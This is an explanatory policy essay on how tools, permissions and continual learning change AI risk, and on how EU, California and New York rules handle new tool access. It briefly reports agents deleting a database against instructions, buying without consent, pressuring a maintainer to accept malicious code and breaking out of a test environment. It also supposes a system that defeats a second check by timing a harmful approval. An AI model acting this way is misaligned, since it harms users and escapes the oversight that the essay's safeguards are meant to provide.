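Forecasting requires only a pattern that has held up so far. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points, so an evaluator can estimate results for an untried budget. Patterns like this work less well for tools. For example, Astra's scores on the Standard harness did not indicate how much better it would do on the Provider Adapter. Evaluators could test their forecasts by predicting a model's score with a new tool before attaching it. If the predictions were usually within five points, evaluators would have a reason to rely on them for similar tools.

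Monitoring doesn't require a prediction, but it detects a problem only after the system has started to act, as happened in AISI's tests. Nobody can monitor a stolen or downloaded copy in this way.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose requiring human approval for high-risk uses. For low-risk uses, developers would define how the system can fail and warn users that these failures can't be fully prevented. Human approval doesn't depend on predicting what the system will do, but as the earlier examples showed, it becomes less reliable when one person has to approve hundreds of actions a day.

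### Systems that learn after release

So far, the model has stayed the same while its tools changed. In continual learning, a model also updates its weights as people use it, so even a test with the right tools can go out of date.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary programming assistant to show how a model can change after testing. The assistant passes its safety tests, then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object, often with good reason, when it refuses a request, so it gradually learns to refuse less. Nobody has attacked it, but the test report no longer describes it. Learning new tasks can also overwrite old abilities, and it could overwrite safety training too, because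 that is stored in the same weights.

If a system looks up saved notes or documents, the company can delete any that contain dangerous instructions, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Saved notes still cause a milder version of the problem. Sharkey and colleagues observe that auditors can check a fixed retrieval database once, but must keep auditing one that grows as the system runs.

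The Oxford initiative suggests that companies could log what a model learns, keep the parts responsible for safety separate from the parts that change, and let regulators observe its behaviour continuously. If interpretability researchers knew which internal features produce refusals, they could also check that those features still worked after every update, which might reveal a problem before the model's behaviour changed. Researchers don't yet have mature tools for any of this. Frequent testing might also teach a model that learns from its conversations to pass the tests. Evaluators could avoid that by testing a copy and keeping the results out of the training data.

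A company could also limit how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested. Suppose the tested model refused 97% of harmful requests, and the company promises a new evaluation if the rate falls by more than two percentage points. The company has to compare each new version with the tested one. If it compares each month's model with the previous month's, a loss of half a point a month never triggers the rule, even though the model refuses only 91% after a year.

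In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said that continual learning had not yet arrived at scale in frontier models and suggested that it may still be some way off. Developers still mostly release updates as separate versions, so evaluators have a fixed model to test each time.

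## Limiting access and permissions

Evaluators can't test a model with every tool it might get, even if the model doesn't change. But a company can decide which tools to connect, and it doesn't have to predict what the model would do with the others. An administrator can also list an agent's accounts, close one, and check that it is closed by trying to log in, which nobody can do with a model's capabilities.

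Stix and colleagues give another reason to start with access. They found that researchers disagree about which capabilities an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, and how much of each would be dangerous. Companies' thresholds for one of these capabilities, automating AI research, weren't comparable. In 2025, Anthropic's first threshold was a system that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was reached once AI had already sped up AI development well beyond its historical rate. A hospital has to decide what to connect to its patient records before researchers settle these questions.

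### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on what surrounds the model. They call their approach the DAP framework, after deployment context, affordances and permissions.

A deployment context consists of a use and a setting. An AI system that transcribes archived documents for an army carries much less risk than one that helps the same army choose targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and the setting is so complex, or leaves so little time to respond, that one failure could quickly cause others. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

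| Part | Steps that Stix and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Decide whether the use and setting are high-stakes. Look for ways a failure could spread to connected systems, for example by having testers play the attacker. |
| Affordances | Check that the task needs the affordance. Consider every action it would enable and what could go wrong, then use permissions to limit it. Consider whether a future system could manipulate users into giving it more. |
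| Permissions | Grant the minimum that the task needs. Weigh the benefits and risks of having less human oversight. Consider whether a future system could manipulate users into granting more. |

A social media site illustrates the difference between affordances and permissions. An agent may be able to open the site and read posts but have no permission to publish. Another may have permission to publish but no connection to the site, so the permission has no effect.

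An unused permission can still matter later. Suppose a company authorised an agent to publish on its site a year ago but never connected it. If someone now connects the agent so that it can read customers' comments, it can immediately publish as well. A company that reviews only the permissions for tools in current use would miss the old permission.

An auditor could record some limits as either a missing affordance or a missing permission. If the agent's account is read-only, the site rejects any post, so the choice makes little difference. But if the account can post and only a sentence in the system prompt forbids it, the limit works only if the model follows that instruction. The auditor should therefore record what enforces each limit.

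### Listing and sorting the tools

The DAP steps require a list of what the agent can access. Product names alone aren't enough, because an agent can reach the same data through different tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives three ways for ChatGPT to access a user's Google Drive: a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login details, and a code tool with the right access tokens. Removing the Drive tool leaves the other two. A better list starts with the things worth protecting, such as the files in the Drive, and includes every way the agent can reach them.

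The next step is to classify the tools. In January 2025, the US standards institute NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, held a workshop with about 140 experts on how to do this. The participants suggested seven ways to classify a tool, including by what it does, how reliable it is, how easily people can monitor its effects, and whether its actions are reversible. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* develops two of these approaches. One divides tools by function into perception, reasoning and action. The other, in the table below, combines a tool's permissions with how trustworthy its environment is.

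| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Looking up documents in a database | Using one particular application | A coding agent in a trusted code repository |
| Untrusted | Researching a question on the web | Using a browser | Controlling a whole computer |

Moving right in the table gives the agent more ways to change things, and moving down exposes it to material that an attacker may have written. The table doesn't cover how many people an action affects or whether anyone can undo it. For those, an auditor can use the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. Its risk factors include reversibility, access to sensitive data and external systems, and the range of actions the agent can take.

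Suppose a housing company with 3,000 tenants wants an agent to handle repair requests. Staff propose six connections, and an auditor sorts them and decides what access the agent should get.

| Connection | Type | Can staff undo the worst action? | Reach | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs inbox | Read | No, if messages leak | Everyone who writes in | Repair requests only |
| Tenant database | Read and write | Edits yes, leaks no | 3,000 tenants | Contact details of the tenant who wrote |
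| Contractors' calendar | Write | Usually | 40 contractors | Bookings in the next two weeks |
| Outgoing email | Write | No | Anyone with an address | Messages to that tenant and the chosen contractor |
| Payments | Write | Sometimes | The company's bank balance | Drafts of payments, which a person sends |
| Web browser | Read and write | Depends on the site | Most of the web | Nothing |

The last column applies the principle of least privilege, a long-standing rule in computer security that a program or person should have only the access a task requires. In the notation used earlier, the company wants the set of affordances *a* with the lowest expected harm H(*a*) for which B(*a*) includes the task. That set doesn't always have the fewest tools. A single browser could replace the calendar, email and payment connections, but three narrow connections would probably be safer.

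In a similar example from IMDA, a coding assistant may not need web search if it has selected, up-to-date software documentation. IMDA also recommends limiting how much an agent decides for itself, for example by making it follow a fixed procedure. The housing company could require its agent to check the tenant's address before booking anyone. This wouldn't change the agent's tools, but it would reduce the chance of sending a plumber to the wrong flat.

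### Confirmation, logs and withdrawal

Some actions are necessary but too risky for the agent to take alone. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's job. Users could also set their own limits, for instance on purchases above a certain price. Approval requests should be short and clear. For complicated work, letting a person edit the agent's plan may be more useful than offering only "approve" or "reject".

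IMDA's rule of thumb is that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. This is harder to apply when several people share an agent. Suppose the housing agent has the finance director's permissions and also takes requests from a clerk. The clerk may be able to get a payment approved by asking the agent, even though the bank would refuse the same request from the clerk. To prevent this, the agent should act with the permissions of whoever made the request, and the company should record who that was.

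According to IMDA, many current authorisation systems have difficulty with shared agents and with agents that start sub-agents, because these systems usually have fixed permissions and assume a single user. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five other agencies from the US and four allied countries released guidance on the risks of agents (CISA, 2026). The risks it lists include privilege escalation, which means gaining more authority than anyone meant to grant. TechInformed reports that the guidance concentrates on critical infrastructure and defence.

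A company can use logs to check whether permissions work as planned. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that the logs distinguish its actions from those of its users, and setting alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access. Logs also help the company keep permissions narrow. If the housing agent hasn't used the calendar for three months, the company can ask whether the agent still needs access.

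A company must also be able to withdraw access quickly. Stopping the agent's program may not be enough, because a sub-agent or scheduled job could still be using the same password or token. It is safer to cancel that password or token at the service that accepts it. A rehearsal would show how long this takes and whether anything keeps running. Even fast withdrawal can't recover data that has already leaked, so it is a poor substitute for narrow permissions where leaks are the main danger.

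### How many tools agents can use

The housing company had six connections to examine, but far more tools are available. Stein, a researcher at the UK's AISI and the University of Oxford, found that the number of public tools agents can use through the Model Context Protocol rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026. The tools came from 19,388 servers, small programs that each offer one or more tools to an agent.

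Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools, which change something outside the agent, rose from 27% to 65% of tool downloads. General-purpose tools, such as browsers and programs that control a computer, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, though they made up only about 14% of published tools. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

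These figures are better evidence of a trend than of how much agents do. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records, and a download doesn't show that an agent called the tool. The analysis treats each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a server with 30 tools counts 30 times even if the user wanted only one. A language model sorted the tools, and human checkers agreed with it 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action, but only 72% of the time on whether it was general-purpose. The data also leave out private tools and many ready-made connections in chatbots. Stein thinks the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

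If the trend is real, limiting access tool by tool will become harder. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious use and an obvious danger, so a company can decide whether to allow it. A browser can download a necessary file or malware, and allowing the browser allows both. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users permit or block particular tools, but prompts them to review potentially risky uses of general-purpose ones. Stein suggests that future permissions could depend on the context of each use. The housing agent could then use a browser to look up spare parts on three suppliers' websites, but not to submit forms on any other site.

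Agents may also write more of their own tools. The share of newly published servers showing signs of help from an AI coding agent rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. People still publish these servers, but an agent that can run code could write a tool when it needs one and never publish it. That tool wouldn't appear in a public count or a company's inventory, so the company would have to limit access to the accounts, files and network connections that any tool must use.

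### Staged release and open weights

A model's developer can also limit access across all its users through staged release, giving the model to a small group first and expanding access if no serious problems appear. The stages can differ in who gets access, which functions they can use, and which safeguards apply.

Different groups can use the same weights with different safeguards. AISI, for example, ran its cybersecurity tests on models with the misuse filters off. A developer could do the same for security professionals who need help with attack code to test their own networks, while giving everyone else a version that refuses. This works only if the developer knows who its customers are, because a stolen password gives a criminal the professional's access. AISI's tests also show that choosing trustworthy users reduces only deliberate misuse, since the agents acted against real people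 without being asked to.

Releasing a model in stages can reveal a fault before it harms many people. Suppose a fault harms one user in 2,000. A trial with 100 users has only about a 5% chance of revealing it. A trial with 10,000 users would almost certainly reveal it, but would harm about five people. Starting with a million users would harm about 500. The second stage is much more informative than the first, but only if the developer waits long enough for reports of harm to arrive.

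A trial is also informative only if early users resemble later ones. Invited testers may be more careful than the public and less likely to attempt fraud, so a trial with few incidents is weak evidence about misuse. IMDA recommends gradual rollout for a different reason, that nobody can test every outcome before an agent operates in a changing environment. Version 1.5 of its framework, published in May 2026, also calls for gradual rollout with continuous monitoring and for least-privilege access, according to *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia.

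A developer that runs a model on its own servers can return to a more restricted stage of release by closing accounts or switching off a function. It loses that option when it publishes the weights. Anyone who has downloaded the file can do whatever a thief could do with a stolen copy. The developer can take down the download page or publish a safer version, but copies already downloaded will still work. A licence can forbid harmful uses but can't physically prevent them.

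A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, so keeping them private at first lets it decide later. Waiting is more useful when the developer expects to learn something important, such as how much a new kind of tool adds to the model's abilities. It achieves much less if an equally capable model is already public, because anyone who wants to misuse such a model can download that one instead.

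Publishing a model also has benefits that an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's servers, can't fully provide. Users can keep private data on their own computers, and no company can cut off their access. Researchers can also look inside the model, as Rodríguez and colleagues did in their study of refusals.

After a model is published, other people still control much of what it can act through. A bank can close an account, an email provider can block a sender, and a website can require proof that a person is present. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require human authentication for consequential actions such as large transfers. These defences are spread over many organisations, and some will be weaker than others. They also don't help when the harm comes from information the model gives its user.

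### What limits cost and how they fail

Limits on access also limit what a system is useful for. Stix and colleagues accept this and expect the loss of usefulness to grow as systems become more capable. Least privilege doesn't settle how much usefulness to give up, because it's unclear what counts as "necessary". Suppose the housing agent handles 70% of 10,000 yearly requests without a browser and 80% with one. The browser isn't strictly necessary, but it saves staff 1,000 requests. If each takes $6 of staff time, the browser is worth $6,000 a year, and the company should leave it out if the expected harm from adding it is greater than that. Often the company can't estimate that harm well enough to be sure. It can start without the browser and see which requests fail, since adding a tool later is easier than recovering from a leak.

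Frequent approval requests also tire the people who check them. IMDA warns about this and about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much once it has performed well. A reasonable response is to ask for fewer approvals. For example, an agent might make 44 bad decisions a year, of which 40 are reversible and cost $50 each, while four are irreversible and cost $5,000 each. If staff review every decision, they tire and stop half of the bad ones. If they review only irreversible decisions, they stop 90% of the bad irreversible ones.

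| What staff review | Reversible mistakes that get through | Irreversible mistakes that get through | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 2 | $11,000 |
| Irreversible actions only | 40 | 0.4 | $4,000 |

The second policy lets through twice as many reversible mistakes but costs less than half as much. The figures here are invented, and the result depends on how much attention people lose. A company can measure its own staff's loss of attention by occasionally sending them a harmless test request that they should reject. This would be one way to follow IMDA's advice to audit human oversight regularly. If tired users can switch approval off, the company should also check whether they have. Claude Code, for instance, has a mode that skips permission checks and is labelled as dangerous.

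Other limits rely on the AI system to follow its instructions or training. Stix and colleagues describe a system that deleted an entire database after being told not to modify the code. In another case, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest option, and it made a purchase without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before irreversible actions. A database account that couldn't delete anything would have prevented the first mistake, and a payment service that waited for the user's confirmation would have prevented the second.

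Enforcement outside the model can also fail if someone configures it wrongly or overlooks another route to the same data. But an administrator can test it directly by attempting the forbidden action from the agent's own account. If the attempt is blocked, that is good evidence that the limit works on that route, and the result doesn't depend on how the model behaves or how the prompt is worded.

Limits that work today may not last, because people have reasons to remove them. Stix and colleagues point to economic and strategic pressure to give capable systems more access, including in high-stakes settings. Users sometimes add connections before developers do. Stein notes that an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built one into their chatbots. If a company refuses every request for access, staff may connect tools themselves. The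 company might do better to offer a narrow official connection that expires after 90 days, so somebody has to justify keeping it.

Stix and colleagues think this pressure will probably lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could obtain, enough access and capability for a single malfunction to cause a loss of control. They argue that if society stays in that state, this is very likely to happen eventually. With a constant 1% risk each year, the chance over a century would be about 63%. But their conclusion holds only if the risk doesn't fall too quickly. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total would stay below 2% however long the state lasted. The argument therefore supports preparing for failure, but doesn't establish how likely failure is. Stix and colleagues recommend avoiding or delaying the state, and otherwise relying on emergency plans, testing,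 monitoring and technical limits on what systems can do.

### Harm through a narrow channel

A more basic objection is that a sufficiently capable system could do great harm with very little access. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a system that talks researchers into connecting it to the internet. Stix and colleagues also expect that future systems may persuade or compel people to grant more access, or get around limits in ways nobody can foresee.

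One way to reduce the risk is to restrict what the system can output. A system that can answer only "yes" or "no" can't write a persuasive letter. It can still pass on information, because 20 answers can distinguish about a million messages, but the recipient would have to know the code. The restriction also makes the system much less useful, since it can't explain its answers or write anything for its users.

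The amount of information a system can output is a poor measure of its danger. For example, a system that checks software updates might answer only "safe" or "unsafe". If that answer alone determines whether an update goes to ten million computers, one wrong "safe" could do more damage than a thousand pages of text that nobody acts on. This is a good reason to consider the deployment context along with affordances and permissions. A company using the system could require a second, independent check, or send each update to 1,000 computers first. Either measure would limit the harm from a wrong answer without changing what the system can output.

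These measures work well against mistakes but are less certain to work against a system trying to defeat them. Such a system might give correct answers for months and approve a harmful update only when it expected the other check to miss it. The two checks would then no longer fail independently, so the company would need to know how well the system can predict what the other check will miss.

A company can remove an unnecessary tool without knowing how capable the model is, but to decide whether the remaining access is safe, it needs at least a rough upper limit on what the model could do with it. The less certain the company is of that limit, the more it should check the system's answers before they take effect.

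## When a change of access requires a new assessment

A company's estimate of what a model could do holds only for the access the company assumed. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit of every decision to expand a system's affordances. They include decisions to give the system new tools, release it to more people, put the model into new scaffolding, move from offline to online training, or loosen a guardrail. The audit would include tests, a risk assessment and scenario planning, in which people work through what might go wrong.

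"A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing" proposes more thorough audits for systems that are more capable or have more access. Checking a weak model's access to a calendar might take an afternoon, while checking a very capable model's access to a payment account might take months.

The European Union has since put much of this recommendation into a code for the largest developers. California and New York have passed laws that mostly let developers decide whether a new tool matters. These rules are aimed at companies that develop models, so a firm that only connects tools to someone else's model has few duties under them.

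### The European code

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". This is the risk that harm from the most advanced models could spread widely enough to affect the European market, public health or society as a whole. The act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can designate other models, and Annex XIII of the act lists a model's tools and its number of users among the criteria. Access can therefore help determine whether the stricter rules apply.

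Developers can meet these rules by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The independent experts who led its drafting had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, according to the statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Companies that sign the code agree to run quick, often automated tests at trigger points, which are changes or dates, fixed in advance, at which they must assess the model again. Each company chooses its own trigger points and has to justify them. The code suggests defining them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it works) or affordances. For example, a company could promise to repeat its tests whenever the model gets a new tool, or whenever customers can use ten times as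 many tokens on a task. If the results are worrying, the company has to look more closely or carry out a full assessment.

In a full assessment, the developer:

1. identifies the risks that the model creates;
2. analyses each one, using tests, a risk model, and an estimate of its probability and severity;
3. decides whether the risks are acceptable;
4. if they aren't, adds safeguards and assesses the model again.

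The developer must do this assessment before it first puts a model on the market, and again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. The code's examples include a material change in the model's affordances through "access to additional tools", more inference compute, and new ways of building the model into AI systems. If the developer makes such a change on purpose and offers it to customers, it must finish the new assessment before the launch. If it only learns of a change later, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the assessment.

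The examples of reasons to reassess also include serious incidents and near misses involving a similar model. Suppose one company's agent tries to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, as happened in AISI's tests. Another company whose model has similar abilities and access may have to reconsider its own safety case, even if its model has never done this.

In the code's glossary, "model" covers different versions of the same model, including "versions with access to different tools". A version with access to email can therefore need its own assessment even if it has the same weights as the version without. This departs from the usual distinction between a model and the tools it uses, but it usefully prevents developers from avoiding reassessment by pointing out that the weights haven't changed.

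The code also requires developers to consider access when they analyse risk. They should take account of the system's architecture, the software that others may build the model into, and the available inference compute, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. Its possible sources of risk include access to tools and physical systems, the number of users and the level of human oversight. The code lists the ability to use tools separately, under capabilities, so a developer could record that a model is good at using a browser even if no current product gives it access to one.

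The decision about whether a risk is acceptable depends more on capability. For each of the main risks, the developer defines tiers by what the model can do, though it may add other measures. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 40% on a set of hacking tasks, and a model scores 30% both before and after it gets an email account. The new account may trigger a full assessment, but the model stays in the same tier even though it now has a way to deliver an attack. The code also requires the developer to consider its risk analysis, so an assessment based only on the tier would be incomplete.

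In its report to the EU's AI Office, the developer has to list the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. This is one of the most useful provisions for handling changes of access. The developer could write, for example, that the case assumes a person approves every program before the model runs it. If a product team later removed that approval, the developer would have a clear reason to reassess, without any need to argue about whether the change was "material".

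Companies must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and companies may show that they comply by means other than the code. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, including by requesting information or recalling a model. According to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement begins a year later for models already on the market when the rules took effect.

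A company that refuses to sign the code must therefore still assess systemic risk, but it hasn't promised to treat a new tool as a trigger point. Even for companies that sign, the code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the act.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter goes far beyond industry practice at the time and could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopt it. That seems right for planned changes by large developers. The code is weaker where developers must judge for themselves whether a change is material, because a company trying to meet a launch date has a reason to decide that it isn't.

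### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers "frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must follow further rules. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

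The law doesn't define "substantially modified", and its wording can be read either way on whether giving an unchanged model a new tool counts. The law defines an AI model as a "machine-based system" that varies in autonomy and can influence its environment. A chatbot that gains the ability to run programs and send email becomes considerably more autonomous, so adding those tools could count as a modification under this definition.

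Other parts of the law suggest the opposite. The rule for counting training compute lists "other material modifications" alongside fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both of which change the weights. The definition of deployment includes making a model available for "combination with other software", which treats the software as separate from the model. This narrower reading fits the wording slightly better.

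The law lets each large developer decide when a model is "substantially modified enough" to require a new report, but the developer has to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides. Two companies could therefore add the same tool to similar models, and only one might have to report it. Outsiders can at least compare what a company does with its published framework. The law also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Frontier developers with less revenue also have to publish transparency reports, but they don't have to publish a framework explaining how they decide when a new one is required.

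The law's own review process is unlikely to change this. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same phrase. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the act. The office could therefore settle whether a new tool counts as a substantial modification, and a rule that named code execution, payments and unsupervised email would make the duty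 clearer.

Earlier drafts of the New York law would have required outside audits, but the final version left them out, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. So even if a developer decides that a tool is a substantial modification, it can carry out the assessment itself. Sharkey and colleagues wanted external auditors as well as internal ones, partly because a company's own auditors share its incentives.

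Both state laws also cover only very large harms. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The office assistant that leaks private data once a year would fall far below this threshold. Neither law counts harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed. The law firm Davis Polk describes this exclusion in the New York act.

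The exclusion matters for tools because harm through a tool always involves other software. If an agent writes a fraudulent message and an email program sends it, the model has clearly contributed. If a fault in the email program sends thousands of harmless drafts to the wrong people, the model probably hasn't contributed. Many cases will fall between these, and an investigator will need records of what each component did.

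Incident reporting rules also differ in scope. Under the European code, a developer reports a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. California allows 15 days for most incidents and requires reports of far fewer, mainly those involving injury, death, catastrophic harm, or certain kinds of deception of the developer by the model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems. Nobody was hurt, so California probably wouldn't have required a report unless the incident involved such deception.

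### What company policies add

California relies on companies to define a substantial modification, so how the law works depends partly on their frameworks. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with the California law, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control, and incident response.

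Anthropic has also proposed requiring developers to update a model's system card, the report they publish on its abilities and risks, if they substantially modify the model. It wants the rules to stay flexible and to apply only to the largest developers. Flexibility has some value, because a list of dangerous tools from 2023 would have missed much of what agents now use. But the proposal depends on the same vague phrase as the state laws, and Anthropic would be one of the companies interpreting it.

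In their 2026 paper on gains from outside the base model, Goemans and colleagues describe the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as focused on assessing and reducing risk before a model is deployed. This works well for a new model with new weights, but less well for a tool added six months later, when the model has already passed its assessment.

A company could address this without waiting for legislation. Its framework could list the access that each assessment covered and require a new assessment before anyone grants more. The product team would then have to show that the list covers an addition, instead of the safety team having to show that the addition is a substantial modification.

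### A worked case: adding code execution and email

Suppose that in February 2027 a large developer sells a model in Europe, California and New York. The model is big enough to fall under all three sets of rules, and the developer has signed the European code. So far the model has only answered questions in a chat window. The developer now adds a code interpreter and an email account to its own chat product.

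Under the European code, the developer first has to decide whether the change is material. It seems clearly material, because the model can now run programs and send the results to strangers, and the code mentions additional tools. The developer therefore assesses the risks again before the launch. It can reuse any part of the earlier assessment that still applies, such as tests of the model's knowledge of chemistry, but it needs new tests and a new risk model for attacks that use email. It gives the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of approving it. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the developer is acting in good faith and provides an interim report.

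In California, the developer checks its own framework to see whether adding the two tools counts as a substantial modification. If it does, the developer must publish a transparency report by the launch, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. Otherwise, it doesn't have to publish a new report. The wording is the same in New York, but the state's new office may by then have adopted a rule that settles whether the tools count.

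In May, a 40-person firm that makes hotel booking software connects the same model to its own code interpreter and email server. The firm uses the model through an API and doesn't change the weights. The model can now do much the same things as in the developer's product, and hotels may supervise it less closely.

The firm has no duty to assess the change under any of these rules. The safety chapter of the European code applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code doesn't cover "mere AI systems". California counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has trained a frontier model with enough computing power of its own. In New York, companies that only host, license or build applications on other developers' models aren't frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and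 Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

| Rules | The developer adds both tools to its own product | The booking firm adds both tools through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues' recommendation | Audit before the launch | Audit before the launch |
| European code | Full assessment before the launch, if the change is material | Nothing from the firm; the developer should have considered foreseeable uses like this one |
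| California's SB 53 | Public report, if the developer's own framework counts the change as substantial | Nothing from the firm |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Public report, if the change is substantial; the state can make rules on this | Nothing from the firm |

The European code partly covers the firm's change through the developer. Customers have connected models to email and code interpreters for years, so this use was foreseeable, and the developer should have considered it before releasing the model. But the developer doesn't know whether the hotels' staff check outgoing messages, or whether the email server can reach every guest on file. As the leak calculation showed, details like these can change the expected harm by a factor of ten.

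If the developer later learns that many customers have connected the model to email, it may have to update its assessment, because the model's integration into AI systems has changed. Signatories of the code have to monitor their models after release and should make it easier for other firms to report serious incidents.

The firm does have other legal duties. Goemans and colleagues mention product liability, data protection, consumer protection and industry-specific rules. If the agent leaks guests' passport numbers, data protection law will probably matter far more to the firm than any law on frontier AI. But much of this law makes firms pay after something goes wrong, which gives them a reason to be careful without specifying what they must test.

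### Changes that nobody decides to make

The worked case has a clear moment of decision, when somebody connects the tools. Risk can also grow without one.

The risks from small additions can accumulate. Suppose a company reassesses its agent only when a single change raises the expected harm by more than 25%. If it adds three tools one at a time, and each raises the expected harm by 10%, it never reassesses the agent, although the total increase is 33% (1.1³ = 1.331). As with a model that drifts, the company should compare each new version with the last one that evaluators assessed.

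Combinations like the office assistant's access to private data and outgoing email are harder to catch, especially if different teams add them. Whether a change requires a new assessment should therefore depend on everything the system will have access to afterward. Someone in the company needs a complete list of that access, because without it neither team can be sure whether a new assessment is required.

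A system may also obtain access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of their test environment. Nobody had proposed that change, so an auditor had nothing to examine beforehand. Under the European code, a serious incident or near miss can trigger a reassessment afterwards. To act earlier, a company has to estimate the system's reachable capabilities in its first assessment and set an alarm for unexpected access, such as a connection to a server that isn't on the approved list.

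Tests and internal uses are another weak point, because many rules depend on when a model reaches the market. The lighter tests in the European code apply throughout a model's life, including before release. In California, large developers have to manage catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Some of the incidents of 2026 took only hours or days, so these summaries are better suited to showing regulators how a company handles internal access than to stopping a particular mistake.

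### Whether to regulate the model, the system, the company, the agent or the cloud

These rules don't cover the booking firm because they apply to the people who train models. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan oppose this focus in their 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. Email illustrates their case. A request for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice doesn't show whether the invoice is real. Training a model to refuse such requests would frustrate honest businesses, while checking who can send 10,000 messages would stop many frauds, whether or not a model wrote the messages.

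The opposite case is mainly practical. Training a frontier model costs so much that only a few companies do it, so a regulator can examine all of them. A safeguard built into the model also reaches every product that uses it, unless someone removes it. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules for models should stay, but they describe three conditions that make these rules less effective. Developers may fail to find out what their models can do, they may be unable to make a known ability safe, or the harm from missing an ability may grow. Their paper concentrates on the first condition.

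Regulating AI systems would put duties on whoever connects the tools. In the worked case, the booking firm knows which guests' records its agent can open, and the model's developer doesn't. But there are a huge number of such firms, and most of their products add nothing dangerous. Goemans and colleagues would concentrate on systems that are significantly more capable than their base model, especially in coding, cybersecurity and AI research. They admit that these systems are hard to find among all the others. The developer could help by telling its customers which tools it tested and what those tests didn't cover.

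This proposal would shift some responsibility from companies that train models to companies that use them, and nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which trains models. It is still reasonable to give a duty to the party with the relevant information, but the developer should remain responsible for dangers that no customer could be expected to find, such as a model refusing less often when it has tools.

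Another approach is to regulate the whole organisation, which Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine. This can catch cases where two teams each add half of a dangerous combination. For example, a company could require extra review for any model that gets a much larger reasoning budget. Goemans and colleagues warn that such rules can turn into box-ticking, that licences may protect established companies from competition, and that no single organisation is responsible for what happens to published weights.

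Rules for agents would apply to delegation itself. They could require each agent to have its own identity, limit what each agent can open, and specify how agents communicate with one another. These measures suit failures that involve several agents, which testing one model alone can't reveal. Goemans and colleagues want better tests of how groups of agents collude or fail to coordinate. Agents left material for one another in AISI's tests, which is a good reason to develop such tests.

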